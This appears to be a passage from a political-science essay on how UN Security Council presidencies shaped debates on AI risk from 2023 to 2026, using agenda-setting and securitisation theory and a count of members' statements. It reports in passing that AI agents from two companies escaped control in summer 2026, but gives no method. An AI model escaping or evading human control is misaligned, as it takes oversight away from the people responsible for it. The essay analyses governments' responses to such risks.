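France continued its work in Paris, where it launched the Paris Call on AI security on 9 November. The call needs no Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it. Its name recalls the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace of November 2018, a set of voluntary principles that states, companies and civil society groups could sign. The United States did not join the 2018 call until 2021, and Russia and China did not sign it. A voluntary text can gather supporters quickly because the governments most likely to object don't take part. Whether it changes what a developer does depends on the developer and its home government.

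The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, under Latvia's presidency, in an open debate on conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. In France's speech, Bonnafont promoted the Paris Call as a source of common standards and supported the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. According to Kilani, he also said that AI should meet the same political, legal and moral demands as any other human activity.

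However, Bonnafont's list of dangers had changed. In Kilani's summary, he mentions loss of control only when recalling the September meeting. He went on to describe automated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, drone attacks and missile design, all of which need people to direct them. He added rivalry over the scarce natural resources that AI development requires, which fits neither of September's headings. The most likely explanation is the Latvian theme, because speakers in a debate about resolving conflicts would naturally draw examples from wars. Still, two months after France had brought loss of control to the Council, its ambassador had little new to say about it there.

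The next event on France's calendar is an international conference on humanity in war, planned for 7 December. It will focus on how armies behave, so it probably won't cover cases such as a model escaping from a company's test.

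## How far a concept note shapes the debate

When France put loss of control before the Security Council in September 2026, most of the governments whose speeches made the news talked about it. France's concept note may have prompted them to, but they had also spent the summer reading about escaped AI agents and might have raised the subject whatever the note said.

### Agenda power and securitisation

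Agenda power is the influence a person gets from deciding what a group discusses, in what order and under what description. If the chair of a school board sets aside an hour for the leaking roof and five minutes for teachers' pay, the board will mostly talk about the roof, even if every member still cares more about pay. If Council presidents have this power, we would expect members to answer the questions in the president's concept note, borrow its examples and mostly leave other subjects alone.

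Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde make a bigger claim about securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone in authority makes a "securitising move" by declaring that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a people. The issue is securitised only if the audience accepts this, which lets the speaker justify exceptional measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow, such as emergency powers or secrecy. They were wary of securitisation and generally preferred governments to handle problems through normal politics.

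In the Council, the presidency makes the securitizing move and the other fourteen members are the audience. Binding action under Chapter VII is the closest equivalent to an exceptional measure. Some members have resisted in almost the theory's own words. At the British meeting in July 2023, Brazil's ambassador asked colleagues not to "overly securitize" AI (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023). At the Korean debate in 2025, China's vice-minister spoke against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the United Nations transcript. He was talking about technological barriers, so he probably had American export controls in mind.

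A Council presidency can set the agenda without securitising an issue. Members may discuss a threat because the presidency asked them to, and then refuse to take exceptional measures against it.

### What the fifteen members raised in 2023 and 2025

The table counts the fifteen members' national statements at the British meeting of July 2023 and the Korean debate of September 2025. It leaves out the Secretary-General, the briefers and states without a Council seat. The counting rule has a separate test for each subject:

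- **Malicious use:** the speaker mentioned AI as a means of cyberattack, disinformation, terrorism, repression or making banned weapons.
- **Loss of control over models:** the speaker described AI itself escaping human control, or turning on people, as a danger. A general wish to keep AI under human control isn't enough.
- **Human control of weapons:** the speaker said that people, not machines, must decide on, control or answer for the use of force. A call for rules on autonomous weapons isn't enough by itself.

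| Subject | In the British note | Members who raised it, 2023 | In the Korean note | Members who raised it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Several examples; a general question about risk | All 15 | A few examples; a direct question about misuse | All 15 |
| Loss of control over models | A hint; no question | 3: China, Ecuador, Mozambique | Nothing | 2: Republic of Korea, Russia |
| Human control of weapons | Military AI only | 6: Brazil, China, Ecuador, Ghana, Malta, United States | Military AI only | 9: Algeria, China, Denmark, France, Greece, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia |

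The table has no figures for December 2024 or September 2026. News reports of the French meeting quote fewer than half of the members, so a count based on them would make the others look silent when they may not have been.

Some of the classification decisions were close. Brazil counts under malicious use because its ambassador was alarmed that AI could design poisons and pathogens, although he didn't say who would use them. Greece counts under weapons because its prime minister wanted human oversight of defensive AI. Britain doesn't count under weapons in 2023 because James Cleverly mentioned "moral questions about accountability for lethal decisions" without answering them. Japan's minister said in 2023 that people should control AI and "not the other way around", and China and Panama made similar general demands in 2025. A looser rule would count at least these three under loss of control,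 but most members would still be missing.

The 2025 figures also depend on a machine transcript. It gives Yoshua Bengio's name as "Joshua Vencio", but the members' arguments are easy enough to follow.

All fifteen Council members raised malicious use at both meetings, so we can learn little from it about how much the concept notes shaped the debate. Korea's note asked about misuse much more directly than Britain's earlier one, but the number of members raising it was already at its maximum.

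The figures for weapons are better evidence, and they suggest that a presidency can't keep a subject out of the debate by not mentioning it. Neither Britain nor Korea asked in its concept note who should decide to fire a weapon, but six members raised the question in 2023 and nine did in 2025.

The increase from six to nine came entirely from the elected seats, all ten of which had changed hands between the two meetings, so it may not be an effect of Korea's greater interest in military AI. The number of permanent members stayed at two, with China and the United States in 2023 and China and France at the later meeting. Some of the new elected members had their own reasons to raise military AI. Pakistan had just fought India, and Slovenia's president said that Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become testing grounds for new military technology.

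### Where members followed the notes

The clearest signs of a concept note's influence are small details that recur in speeches. Britain wrote in its note that AI could flag ceasefire breaches and help clear mines, and Gabon's representative listed ceasefire monitoring and mine detection among AI's uses for UN missions. Britain also mentioned sanctions monitoring, as did Japan. Mozambique's deputy minister openly credited the British note, saying that it "accurately stated" AI's potential to transform societies for the better, then turned to disease, climate change and natural disasters.

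Britain had also asked how AI could strengthen the UN's own peace and security work. Most members answered, some in detail. Switzerland's ambassador described a prototype that a Zurich university was building for the UN's crisis centre, to explore how AI could help protect civilians and peacekeepers. Without Britain's question, a foreign ministry writing about the dangers and promise of AI might not have thought of the crisis centre.

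This evidence has limits, because diplomats had been using the same examples for years. Ecuador's ambassador pointed out that the Council had backed new technology for peacekeepers in a resolution of March 2020 and a presidential statement of May 2021. Gabon's speechwriter could have taken the example of ceasefire monitoring from many other UN papers.

Korea asked more pointedly about the Council itself. The United Nations description of the Korean debate invited states to consider the Council's potential role in using AI's opportunities and reducing its risks. Several members replied with specific ideas:

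- Slovenia wanted the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI.
- Somalia wanted regular monitoring of new AI threats.
- Guyana said that parties were already using AI to get round sanctions, and suggested that the Council use AI to catch them.

In 2023, members more often described the Council's role in general terms. Malta, for example, called it "an important anticipatory role". The more specific question asked in 2025 probably helped members to answer more precisely, although they had also had two more years to think.

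The agenda topic for the American meeting of December 2024 did not exclude any aspect of AI, but Yann LeCun left military AI aside. The meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), lists the topic simply as "Artificial intelligence", while the topic of Britain's meeting had included "opportunities and risks".

### The awkward case of 2025

Korea's concept note did not mention loss of control. If a presidency could keep a subject out of a debate by omitting it from the note, loss of control should have been absent from the September 2025 debate.

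Bengio discussed loss of control at length. He told members that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still didn't know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. He linked the problem to existing harm, including chatbots that had endangered people in a mental health crisis. He also wanted technology for verifying international agreements on AI, because countries that don't trust each other would need to check each other's compliance.

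The UN press release made loss of control look more prominent in Bengio's speech than it was. In the transcript, his three risks come in the order concentration of power, malicious use and loss of control. The press release puts loss of human control first and concentration of power last.

President Lee Jae Myung, whose government had written the note, also went beyond it. He said that if "this formidable tool were to escape human control", the world would face a dystopian future. But he illustrated this loss of control with disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which are mostly malicious uses of AI by people.

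Russia is the other member in the 2025 count because it warned of an uncontrolled AI race. Its representative ended by saying AI must never dominate humans. The United States raised the subject only to dismiss it. Michael Kratsios called worry about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation and a danger to progress.

Britain's statement is harder to explain, because it raised superintelligence without saying that such a system might stop obeying. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council that superintelligence was on the horizon, "able to operate, coordinate and act on our behalf". A system that acts on our behalf is still doing what we want. The dangers he listed were new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, miscalculation and unintended escalation.

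He must have known about loss of control, because in the same speech he praised Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is in Britain. He may have left it out because Korea had asked about misuse, which would be an example of agenda power. Or he may have thought it fitted poorly with his main message, that the only way forward was "resilience" and learning to use AI safely. Resilience is hard to argue for if nobody can stop the machine. We can't tell from one speech which explanation is right.

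The chair, a permanent member and one of the briefers, Bengio, all raised loss of control, so the Korean note didn't keep it out of the debate. The other thirteen members had just heard Bengio's warning, but the speeches they read out didn't describe loss of control as a danger.

### Other explanations for the change in 2026

Bengio briefed the Council in both 2025 and 2026. Xinhua's report of the later meeting shows that he named the same three threats each time, in a different order. He can't be the main reason governments paid more attention in 2026, because he had given much the same warning a year earlier to little effect.

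The British meeting supports the same conclusion. Jack Clark of Anthropic told members in 2023 that AI was unpredictable, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that it carried a risk of human extinction. Twelve of the fifteen members still didn't raise loss of control. This may be partly because most speakers bring a finished text, so a briefer can usually influence only what speakers add on the spot, as when Switzerland's ambassador quoted Zeng's line that AI should never pretend to be human.

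The company heads who joined Bengio in 2026 may have mattered more than the concept note. 尚 and 谭 report that all four briefers agreed that the rapid development of AI posed risks and challenges for regulators. Two of the briefers ran the companies whose agents had escaped, which makes the warning harder to ignore than the same warning from a professor.

AI improved enormously between the British and Korean meetings, as Lammy told the Council, but the number of members who raised loss of control fell from three to two. Governments' concern doesn't seem to follow the technology closely. In 2023, Mozambique told the Council that AI models had already become "self-programming machines" in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which greatly overstated what they could do. In September 2026, Reuters was still reporting warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves.

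The break-ins of summer 2026 best explain the timing of France's meeting. At the Korean debate, France's representative spoke about disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons but didn't mention the risk of AI models escaping control. One day short of a year later, France's foreign minister chaired a meeting on that risk.

However, the incidents make it hard to isolate the effect of the French note. They led France to call the meeting and gave every other government something to say about loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary might have talked about escaped agents that September even if the note had been about another subject.

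At Latvia's debate in November, France's ambassador said little about loss of control, although the incidents were still recent. The theme had changed. This is the best single piece of evidence in the series that a concept note's theme influences what states discuss, but it is only one speech.

**Governments' existing positions** explain very well what members wanted to do, as opposed to what they talked about. Kratsios had dismissed existential risk in 2025. He addressed worries about control in 2026 because France had changed what he had to talk about, but he rejected global governance both times.

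Russia's argument barely changed either, even though Korea had asked about responsible use and France about dangers. In its 2025 speech, Russia had already complained about Western seats and said it preferred other UN forums.

This evidence suggests that a presidency can make a subject more or less prominent in members' speeches but has little influence over their conclusions. Four meetings can't prove this, particularly since each had a different host, only the permanent members took part in all four, and three were briefings while one was an open debate. There is also no way to know what members would have said in September 2026 if they had been given the Korean note, or if that summer's break-ins hadn't happened.

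Other members may also influence the note. A presidency talks to them while it prepares a meeting, and it has good reason to choose a subject they are ready to discuss. The note would then match the speeches without having caused them. Another weakness is that counting mentions gives Ecuador's brief remark about alignment the same weight as Mozambique's several paragraphs. Drafts of the same minister's speech from before and after the note arrived would be far better evidence, but foreign ministries don't publish those.

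### Why the debates haven't led to decisions

Securitisation is easier to judge than agenda power because it should lead to exceptional measures, and the Council has taken none on AI. It has also taken few ordinary measures. Three organisations that follow the Council agree that it has done little on AI, but they emphasise different obstacles.

The Stimson Center emphasises speed and structure. It finds it ironic that an institution whose permanent membership still reflects 1945 is trying to deal with technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". Most technologies do, but speed and structure can't be the whole explanation, because the Council's procedures were just as old in September 2026, when it agreed on its terrorism statement. Members had long accepted terrorism as a threat to the peace, so they only had to add technology to an existing concern.

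Security Council Report, in its March 2026 report on technology, and New York University's Center on International Cooperation both put more weight on the Council's lack of any routine for following up on its meetings.

The speeches support the proposals from Security Council Report and the Center, because members and briefers keep making similar modest ones. In July 2023, Yi Zeng suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security. No member took up the idea in the speeches that followed. Nearly three years later, Security Council Report proposed much the same thing, an informal expert group. The Center's proposed recurring briefings resemble the ones Slovenia's president had already requested.

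Better routines would help but wouldn't settle the disagreement about who should act. In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's theory, the outcome depends on whether the audience accepts that there is a threat. A Council presidency also has to convince members that the Council is the right body to deal with it. In a 2025 speech, Russia called the AI race a possible existential risk but said it was difficult to see how AI fitted the Council's mandate.

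Mozambique came closest to saying what would persuade it when it told the Council in 2023 that, if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. The incidents of 2026 probably fall short of that standard, and Mozambique had left the Council by then. The treaty it had in mind was also one between governments, which the Council wouldn't need to write.

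Much of the activity on AI governance is already outside the Council. Reviewing the week of the French meeting, the Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving forward on three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and new UN processes open to every country. It thought these efforts might eventually come together in those UN processes, which are separate from the fifteen-member Council.
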